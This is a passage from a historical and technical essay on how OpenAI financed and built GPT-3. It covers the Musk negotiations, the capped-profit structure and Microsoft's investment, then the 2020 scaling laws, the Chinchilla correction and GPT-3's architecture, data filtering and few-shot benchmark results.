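While Microsoft was deciding, OpenAI's founders were trying to change its structure. By summer 2017 they and Musk agreed that it would need a for-profit company, but not on who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him in September that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk called off the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. By OpenAI's account, the investor Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs.

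The founders next considered how much they could raise in donations. Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. The founders also considered selling digital tokens to the public, but some of OpenAI's safety researchers worried about the effects and Musk refused to support the idea.

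In January 2018, Brockman wrote that the people OpenAI had approached had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. These were the same people, with the same opinion of OpenAI's chances, so the difference came from what a charity can offer. A charity has no shareholders and can't pay out profits, so someone who gives it $100 million gets nothing back even if it succeeds completely. An investor who thinks success is unlikely may still invest if the possible return is large enough. A charity can't give its staff shares either, and Brockman reported that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay.

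The competition was also very well funded. Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses were around $250 million in 2016, not counting compute. OpenAI's nonprofit had received about half that amount in total donations by 2024.

In the same email, Karpathy made many of the points people would later make about GPT-3. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He wrote that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that anyone could quickly reimplement a published advance. He concluded that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, where profits from self-driving cars would pay for the research. He saw no other way to match Google's funding within a decade. Musk agreed, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December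 he told his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and put their chance of staying relevant at zero.

Musk's case fits poorly with the view that conviction and capital were enough. He believed that compute would decide the contest, probably more strongly than anyone at Microsoft did, and he could afford much of it. But he and OpenAI could not agree on terms, so they parted.

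### The capped-profit company

By March 2018 Altman was working on a compromise in which four or five large companies might invest in OpenAI for a limited profit, at that stage up to 50 times their money. They seemed willing to invest just to get access to its technology. When news of a commercial arm reached Microsoft, Scott wondered whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had paid for an open research effort so that it could become a closed business.

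A year later OpenAI (2019) announced the result, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Legally it was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner, while employees and investors had a claim on the profits as limited partners. The first investors included Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures.

The cap limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each partner and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell.

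The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a stake in the partnership, and those members could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors also had to sign an agreement that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns. OpenAI could now offer people a profit without giving any of them the kind of control that Musk had wanted.

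A large enough investor could still block major decisions. According to GeekWire, the partnership agreement required limited partners who had contributed most of the money to approve decisions such as a merger or a change of structure. Microsoft accounted for 85% of the total after its 2019 investment, which gave it an effective veto. If that share includes Microsoft's full $1 billion, the other investors together had put in about $180 million.

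Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, which OpenAI changed before publishing. The draft stated that OpenAI had not been able to raise "that much money as a nonprofit", while the published version mentions only a wish to raise more capital while serving the mission. OpenAI also cut a remark that it was open to earning money from licensing, and four months later it sold Microsoft a commercial licence. The structure lasted until October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation with conventional shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

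### The billion dollars from Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In exchange it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got the licence. Eighteen months earlier, Scott had not been sure what Microsoft would gain from spending a small fraction of that amount.

The best evidence of what changed is *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange from 12 June 2019 that became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott called it a mistake to have dismissed the AI laboratories while they were competing over "game-playing" stunts. He began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Looking into the gap between Microsoft and Google had made him "very, very worried".

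His main example was BERT-large, the bigger version of Google's 2018 model. Microsoft had the published design but needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Scott reckoned that Google had had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked.

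BERT-large has 340 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as GPT-2. The Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 about as quickly, but they used borrowed code and Google's processors, whereas Microsoft was trying to build the capability itself. Scott wrote that Microsoft's core deep learning teams were very small and that their ambitions had been "constrained". He warned that even with more resources, they would "have to go through a learning process to scale up". The remark about ambitions supports the belief claim, at least for Microsoft. The rest of his account counts against the money claim, because one of the world's richest companies could not solve its engineering problems with money alone. But Scott was arguing for a large investment, so he had a reason to make Microsoft's position look as bad as he honestly could.

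Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as an explanation of "why I want us to do this". He also wanted the email to spur on Microsoft's infrastructure staff. Bill Gates, Microsoft's cofounder, disagreed. Nadella said in his deposition for the Musk case that Gates was clearly "wanting us to just do our own", meaning AI developed inside Microsoft. Nadella said that he and Scott had driven the decision because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models was more promising than the other approaches of the time.

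At the trial in May 2026, GeekWire reported, Nadella called Microsoft's investment in OpenAI a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. He added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

In an email of 14 July 2019, Hood remarked that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", and so neither very constraining nor very altruistic. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make its real money from Azure rather than from its capped return. OpenAI planned to spend billions on computing, and under the deal it would have to buy that computing from Microsoft. Even if OpenAI never earned a profit, Microsoft would get some of its money back as sales.

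### Whose conviction was it?

OpenAI's founders were convinced, well before they had much evidence, that whatever approach worked would need enormous amounts of compute, and they started looking for the money before they knew which approach they would spend it on. Their conviction was not about language models. In January 2018, five months before GPT-1, they were already looking for billions, and Brockman told Musk that self-play was the credible path for software. Even in December 2018, two months before GPT-2, Altman's progress report to Musk began with Dota and robot hands. He then mentioned fast progress on language, and hoped that OpenAI could generate short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year.

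Microsoft's motives are harder to separate. Nadella's deposition is the clearest statement that its leaders believed in language models, but he gave it years later, when Musk was suing the company and ChatGPT had made the decision look wise. Scott's email is better evidence because he wrote it a month before the deal, though large parts are blacked out. In what remains, he writes about Google's lead, Microsoft's weak infrastructure and the ambition of rival laboratories, and the only language model he names is BERT. He could have written that email out of fear of Google, without any firm view on how far language models would scale. Hood didn't need such a view either to see the appeal of a customer that needed a huge amount of computing.

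Nadella also testified that Microsoft had backed a laboratory that no one else was willing to fund. Probably no one else was willing to provide a billion dollars in 2019, but other large companies had shown interest in investing smaller amounts in 2018, and Hoffman and Khosla Ventures had already invested.

Microsoft was slower than OpenAI to believe in scaling and wanted more evidence. It refused to pay for scaling when the only results were in games, then agreed after Google and OpenAI had shown what Transformers could do with text. Neither BERT nor GPT-2 had needed Microsoft's $1 billion, which arrived in time for GPT-3.

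## The 2020 scaling laws and the error in them

GPT-2's results suggested that larger models would keep improving, but OpenAI could not work out from four models how much it would gain by spending hundreds of times as much on a single one. In January 2020, six months after the Microsoft deal, a team of ten published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), which gave formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its training data and its compute. The paper also gave advice on how to divide a budget between size and data, but DeepMind showed two years later that this advice was wrong.

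### What OpenAI measured

The team trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so the largest was about the size of GPT-2. These counts leave out the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in a model's vocabulary, because the trend looked cleaner without them. The training text was WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset with about 23 billion tokens, and the team trained some models on as little as a thousandth of it. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, so it went over the text several times.

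As long as nothing else held the model back, the loss followed a power law in each quantity:

| Quantity | Predicted loss, in nats per token | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Tokens of text, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

The compute formula assumes the laboratory picks the best model size for each budget. Compute has the smallest exponent because a bigger budget must cover both a bigger model and more text. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, so it falls to 2.37 at ten petaflop/s-days and 2.11 at 100.

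The network's proportions had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. A laboratory could therefore spend its money on size without first searching for the ideal shape.

### From a belief to a budget

OpenAI believed in scaling before it had these results. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* quotes an interview in which Sam Altman recalled a "religious level belief" that the improvement wouldn't stop, and added, "Then we got the scaling results". The dates fit his account, since the Microsoft deal came before the laws were published. The laws therefore cannot explain why anyone gave OpenAI the money. They better explain why it spent so much on one language model. 12 Grams of Carbon presents the paper as an answer to where OpenAI should put its next dollar.

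Suppose someone at OpenAI had asked in early 2020 for the compute that GPT-3 eventually used, about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP or 3,600 petaflop/s-days. The formula predicts a loss of 1.76 nats for that much compute, against 2.28 for the estimated 22 petaflop/s-days used for GPT-2. Perplexity would fall from about ten to about six, equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens instead of ten. Managers could compare that gain with the price. They could also pay for a few medium-sized runs first and cancel the big one if the losses were higher than the formula predicted.

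The forecast was still a long extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, a standard run of the largest model in the study would have needed about 14 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 took more than 250 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that their formulas eventually contradict each other. The amount of training text they recommended grows so slowly with compute that the compute formula comes to predict a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down at or before that point. GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of that estimate.

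Like Baidu's curves, the forecast covered only the loss, and the team warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

### Is a forecast an invention?

There is a reasonable case that, on the narrow definition of invention, OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws were careful measurement and not an invention. Power laws for language were not new, and Kaplan and colleagues named the Baidu group's work from 2017 and 2019 as perhaps the closest to their own. The networks and the training objective were standard. Kaplan and colleagues also had no solid theory of why the laws hold, and there is still reason for caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes a scaling law as a "local empirical model" and not a universal theorem.

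DeepMind's researchers, however, later credited this paper with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. Getting clean lines also took some technique. A batch above a certain critical size wastes compute, and that critical size increases as the loss falls, so no single batch size is right for every run. The team used an earlier OpenAI theory of batch sizes to estimate how much compute each run would have needed at an efficient batch size. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a practitioner's essay from August 2026, complains that people now think of scaling laws as "obvious and almost trivial". A few procedural mistakes made part of this paper's result wrong, which supports the complaint.

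The scaling laws are best counted as a discovery, and as an invention only in the widest sense. They slightly weaken the methods claim, because they gave OpenAI a new way to plan a large run, though not a new kind of network to train. OpenAI could still have trained GPT-3 without them, on belief alone, but it would have known much less about what it would get for its money.

### Where the extra compute should go

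GPT-2 had not settled whether extra compute should go into a larger model or longer training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of tokens to C^0.27, where C is compute. By their estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Large models learned more from each token, so the most efficient plan was to train a very large one and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

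OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. This followed the direction the formula recommended but stopped well short of the recommended size, though people often describe GPT-3 as a direct product of the formula. For the same amount of compute, the published fit gives a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, trained on only 100 to 170 billion tokens.

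Other laboratories continued to build larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

### DeepMind's correction

In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported on more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. One was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and pick out the lowest loss at every level of compute. Another was to fix nine budgets and vary the model size within each, which gives a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

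L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The next term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for limited training.

The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. Model size and training data should therefore grow about equally, so with ten times the compute, the model should be roughly three times larger and train on three times the text. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. The team tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a large range of tasks. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

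By the same rule, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's training compute in 2020 to train a model of about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, on about a trillion tokens of text. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Setting C to 3.14 × 10^23 gives N ≈ 5.1 × 10^10 and D ≈ 1.0 × 10^12.

The loss formula gives an estimate of the waste. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3's size and data they give:

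L = 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

Four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss comes from the data term, so the model was trained on too little text for its size. Training could have reached the same loss with as little as 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP, using 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. By this calculation, OpenAI wasted about two-thirds of the compute it used to train GPT-3.

That figure is probably too high, because DeepMind's fit also contained an error. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the data and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, the equivalent run that needs the least compute has 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens and takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so about 40% of the compute was wasted. The lower figure is more trustworthy because, as the 2026 online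 essay *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* points out, the corrected fit agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. Both figures are rough, because DeepMind fitted its formula to a different collection of text.

The 40% waste had little effect on GPT-3's loss. If OpenAI had put the whole budget into the 51-billion-parameter model, the two sets of constants predict a loss only 0.02 to 0.04 nats lower, or 1–2%. Developers who took the mistake further wasted more compute. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, but the corrected formula predicts almost exactly the loss that GPT-3's budget could have reached with the better split.

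An oversized model also needs more computation every time someone uses it. GPT-3 needs 3.4 times as much arithmetic per token as a 51-billion-parameter model. For the same reason, developers have since used far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a small model that many people use soon saves more computation than the extra training required.

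### Why the first answer was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the parameters. In OpenAI's runs it rose during a short warm-up and then fell gradually to zero over 131 billion tokens. A model usually improves noticeably as the rate approaches zero and its corrections become finer. At 30 billion tokens, a model in such a run was still making coarse corrections, so its loss was higher than it would have been in a run designed to end there. DeepMind's team thought these higher losses had helped tilt OpenAI's result towards large models.

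It was a plausible explanation, and it turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated OpenAI's procedure and then corrected one thing at a time:

| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, reproduced | about 0.88 |
| Compute in the output layer included | 0.70 |
| Warm-up also corrected | 0.60 |
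| Optimizer also tuned, with no learning-rate decay | 0.52 |

(The starting point is 0.88 because that was OpenAI's result at a fixed batch size. The better-known 0.73 includes its correction for batch size.)

The output layer turns the network's final numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer out of its counts of both model size and compute. The omission makes a difference of about 5% for a model of GPT-2's shape. But one of the small models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 393,000 parameters by OpenAI's count and another 6.4 million in its output layer. Training it took about 17 times as much arithmetic as the count implied. Tiny models therefore looked much more efficient than they were, while the figures for large models were nearly right. A line fitted through both rises too steeply, so the exponent, which is the line's slope, is too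 high.

The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. By DeepMind's ratio, a model with 10 million parameters needs only about 200 million tokens, so its ideal run would finish when the warm-up was an eighth complete. At small budgets, only a very small model could get through enough text to start learning properly, which again made the best size look too small at those budgets. OpenAI had also used similar settings at most sizes for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. When Porian and colleagues tuned it for each size, the exponent came close to DeepMind's 0.50. Their learning rate never decayed, so the decay cannot be the main cause of the error.

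Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion without training any large models. They assumed DeepMind's loss formula was correct, simulated 20 models in OpenAI's range of sizes, and counted parameters as OpenAI had, without embeddings. This gave an exponent close to 0.73. By their formula, embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, and a larger share of smaller models. If OpenAI had studied only models with at least a billion parameters, excluding embeddings would have caused little error.

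Researchers still use parts of OpenAI's formula. *Skaling* (2026) combined its way of joining the size and data terms with DeepMind's exponents. On one large set of runs, the hybrid predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the error of DeepMind's formula. OpenAI's original formula did less well in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), which fitted several laws to runs with a single ratio of text to parameters and tested them on other ratios. It explained 50% of the variation in loss, while DeepMind's explained 78%.

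### The dispute of July 2026

In June 2026 the AI researcher Lilian Weng reviewed the history in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, although the technical argument had seemed to be over by the end of 2024. Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising language models at OpenAI when the original paper came out, soon replied with a blog post, "Scaling Laws, Honestly". Almeida wrote that the first law was wrong because of a bug. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, shared the post and added that the bug had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on oversized, undertrained models.

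The story then spread on Chinese social media. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, whose headline declares OpenAI disgraced and a trillion in compute wasted, alleges a deception in three steps. It says OpenAI gave every model the same 130 billion tokens, then let the learning rate fall to zero, which flattened the curves and made the models seem to have nothing more to learn. It says OpenAI covered this up by writing that results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule".

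The 2020 paper contradicts much of this. The team never concluded that more text was useless. They found a larger exponent for data than for parameters, and they advised stopping early because the same compute would do more in a larger model, not because models had finished learning. The sentence about schedules is in the paper, but it refers to results "at convergence", after training has run its course. The published comparison of schedules used one model with 3 million parameters, which is thin support for any general statement, and it isn't evidence about the early-stopped runs the team recommended. In the caveats at the end of the paper, the team come close to admitting this when they say they had not tried higher learning rates on runs that stopped before convergence. Almeida was right that this was a weak spot, but the team published their schedule, token count and doubts, so they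 were not hiding anything.

The schedule's long decay, which both Almeida and DeepMind's team blamed for the error, turned out not to be essential. But correcting the warm-up, which is also part of the schedule, moved the exponent from 0.70 to 0.60. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still attributes the bias to OpenAI's use of the early part of training runs.

Wallstreetcn also reports that a French model learned some grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than an English one, and treats this as evidence that the laws measure only how wasteful English is. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traces the claim to a reader's comment under Almeida's post. It adds that Almeida admits missing the bug too, and wants only a corrective note on the original paper.

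That essay is too generous in arguing that any team doing the same study in 2020 would have got the same biased curve. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their result went the opposite way from Baidu's, in which the data grew faster than the model. The two results were not strictly in conflict, because Baidu had looked for the best model for a given dataset, not for a given budget. But the difference was still a reason to check before advising everyone to hold back on data.

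### Straight lines and rising costs

The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which would stand even if OpenAI had got the split right. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he argues that the laws behind the rush to scale show very poor returns. The charts look encouraging because both axes are logarithmic. Each step to the right multiplies the compute by ten, so a straight line that slopes gently downwards means that steady gains require exponentially more compute.

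OpenAI's compute formula shows the effect:

| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | Predicted loss, in nats | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

The last increase takes 9,000 petaflop/s-days, compared with 9 for the first, and yields a smaller gain. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that each halving of the error takes a million times as much compute, and called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". His arithmetic is right, since with an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about 1.05 million, times the compute.

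But this figure relies on a formula in which the loss could in principle fall to zero. DeepMind's formula includes a floor, the constant E, and a better model could remove only the part of the loss above it. Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute with DeepMind's original constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones. These multiples are still large, though far below a million, and each halving requires more compute than the last. Small reductions near the floor may also matter more than they appear to, as Kaplan and colleagues suggested.

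The price of a unit of compute can also change. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that compute in these laws is an abstract quantity of work, and that the practical burden also depends on how efficiently hardware and software carry it out. Efficiency gains can keep progress affordable even if the curve stays just as flat. Ord's point is then a prediction about whether efficiency and spending can keep up. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards.

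In 2020 this objection mattered little to OpenAI. Language models were still cheap enough that OpenAI, with a billion dollars behind it, could afford to use more than 150 times GPT-2's compute on the next one. It could not afford many more increases of that size.

### A good bet on a partly wrong formula

OpenAI's bet depended much more on the forecast that loss would keep falling than on the advice about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Loss did keep falling, at roughly the predicted pace. The advice was wrong, but the mistake did little harm because loss changes slowly with scale, which is also why scaling is expensive. A model more than three times too large had a loss only 1–2% higher than necessary.

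This counts against the scaling laws being the secret technique behind GPT-3. A rival with no formula that picked a size between 20 and 200 billion parameters and trained on as much text as its budget allowed would have reached nearly the same loss. Believing that a large run was worth paying for would have mattered more to that rival than knowing the scaling exponents.

Technical knowledge was still valuable. Knowing the right split between model size and training data would have saved OpenAI between 40% and two-thirds of its compute, the equivalent of a budget 1.6 to 3 times larger. Having money did not guarantee that knowledge. Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind all trained oversized models before DeepMind ran the 400 smaller experiments that exposed the error.

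## GPT-3: what was new, what was not and what it cost

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, ten months after the Microsoft deal. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2. That is accurate for the network, but it understates the work on the training text and the hardware. It also leaves out the main result, that the model could perform many tasks after seeing only a few examples in its prompt.

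| Part of GPT-3 | Origin | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token objective, layer design, vocabulary | GPT-2 | inherited |
| Sparse attention in alternate layers | OpenAI's Sparse Transformer, 2019 | inherited |
| Eight model sizes trained on the same amount of text | OpenAI's scaling-law experiments | inherited |
| Filtered web pages and the mixture of sources | WebText, extended with a trained filter | engineered |
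| Splitting one model across many GPUs | known in principle, rebuilt for a model ten times larger | engineered |
| Strong few-shot learning | weak signs in GPT-2 | discovered |

### An old network, made larger

GPT-3 has 96 layers to GPT-2's 48, and represents each token with 12,288 numbers instead of 1,600. These two changes account for nearly all of the increase in size. A Transformer of this design has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where width is the number of values representing each token. This gives 174 billion for GPT-3 and 1.5 billion for GPT-2. The context length also doubled, to 2,048 tokens.

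The only change to GPT-2's design was in the attention. In GPT-2, each position in a passage can draw on every earlier position. Half of GPT-3's layers still work this way, while the others use a sparse pattern in which each position draws mainly on nearby ones. Rewon Child and Scott Gray, who had developed the Sparse Transformer at OpenAI with Radford and Sutskever, contributed the sparse attention.

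The change to attention can't have saved much computation. By a rough count, comparing positions with one another would have taken only about 3% of GPT-3's arithmetic even with ordinary attention in every layer. OpenAI didn't publish a version with ordinary attention throughout, so outsiders can't tell whether the change affected quality.

OpenAI also left out newer methods on purpose. Brown and colleagues called algorithmic innovation in language models over the previous two years "enormous" and listed many new techniques, including BERT's. They thought it very likely that some of these would improve GPT-3. They kept the plain design partly to study learning from prompts and partly because it made such a large model simpler to build. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen called the result a "magnificently obsolete architecture". On the narrow definition of invention, then, the methods claim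 is about as true of GPT-3 as it could be.

### A filter trained on Reddit's taste

GPT-3 needed far more text than Reddit links could supply, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl, the web archive it had rejected for GPT-2, and built a filter for it.

They trained a simple classifier to tell good documents from raw Common Crawl pages. The good examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. The classifier gave every page a score between 0 and 1, and the team then kept pages at random, with a probability that depended on the score. The published rule works out as:

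probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

A page that scores 1 always stays. The chance of staying is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and about 0.2% at 0. The team let in a few low-scoring pages so that the model would also train on text unlike the good examples. They reported that the filter lowered the loss on several other kinds of text. Reddit users' votes had directly determined which pages were used for GPT-2, and for GPT-3 the same votes helped to train a program that could score pages no Reddit user had seen.

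The filter cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The team also removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the datasets by another 10% on average, and then mixed in smaller collections that they trusted more:

| Source | Times seen | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2, the enlarged WebText | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
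| First book collection | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Second book collection | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

GPT-3's training stopped at 300 billion tokens, though people sometimes give the amount of training text as 499 billion, the size of the whole collection. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages.

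None of this required a new theory, but people had to notice which text made a model worse and find an efficient way to remove it from an archive too big for anyone to read. As with GPT-2, the claim that the methods were not new is weakest for the data.

### One model across many GPUs

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 GPUs. Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, calculated that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. A V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, so storing the model alone would take 22 of them. Training takes several times more memory, because the computer also has to store a correction for every parameter and running averages of past corrections.

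The team split the model across GPUs in two ways. They cut the large tables of numbers inside each layer into slices, so that several GPUs each did part of one multiplication. They also gave different layers to different groups of GPUs, which passed their results along. Slicing layers makes the GPUs exchange data constantly, while splitting the model by layers can leave some GPUs idle, so the balance between the two affects how much of the hardware is in use. The team could choose the model's exact proportions to suit the layout of the GPUs because the scaling-law experiments had shown that proportions hardly affect the loss.

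Other laboratories had already split models across processors, as Google did with Mesh-TensorFlow in 2018. By early 2020 Nvidia had reached 8 billion parameters, Google 11 billion and Microsoft 17 billion. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest of these. Brown and colleagues use only a few sentences to describe how they split the model, so a rival would have had to work out most of the details again.

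The paper lists what each of its 31 authors contributed. Seventeen worked on training infrastructure, ways of splitting the model, faster GPU code, numerical precision or the clusters. The list also credits Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up models of this type, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving. OpenAI evidently regarded conviction as a contribution to the research, but many more authors are credited for engineering.

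### Learning from the prompt

Like GPT-2, GPT-3 got no further training for individual tasks. Brown and colleagues tested it in three conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one solved example, and the few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so it kept nothing from the examples once the next prompt began.

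For most tests, the team drew the examples at random from the task's training set. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave each option. On other questions, the model had to write out the answer.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0%, looking things up |
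| Natural Questions, factual questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5%, looking things up |
| CoQA, reading comprehension (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE, high-school English exams | 45.5% | 45.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% |

GPT-2 had scored 55 on CoQA, 4.1% on Natural Questions and 11.5 in French to English. Most of the earlier systems in the last column had trained on labelled examples of the task, so GPT-3 was at a disadvantage. The translation result is less impressive than it looks, because the team said they didn't know that field well and doubted that 35.0 was the best earlier score.

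On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-large scored 69.0 after training on about 125,000 examples, and the best system scored 89.0.

The LAMBADA result shows that better prompts can also substitute for size. The test requires exactly one word, but an ordinary prompt doesn't indicate this, so a language model often gives probability to longer continuations. The team rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, and after several examples the model followed the format. With this prompt, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 78.1%, ten points more than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model scored without it. The improvement came from a change in method, though one that took very little work.

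### Sums and scrambled words

The standard tests could not show whether GPT-3 was learning anything from its prompt, because the web is full of translations and quiz questions that it may have already seen in training. The team therefore invented tasks unlikely to appear online.

OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic on 2,000 random problems of each type, after giving it 50 solved examples. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. It solved about a quarter of the four-digit problems and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right.

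Memorisation explains little of this. The team searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. When the model was wrong, it had often forgotten to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, made a similar argument about five-digit sums. There are ten billion of them, and GPT-3 could have memorised a tenth only if such sums made up about 1% of its training text.

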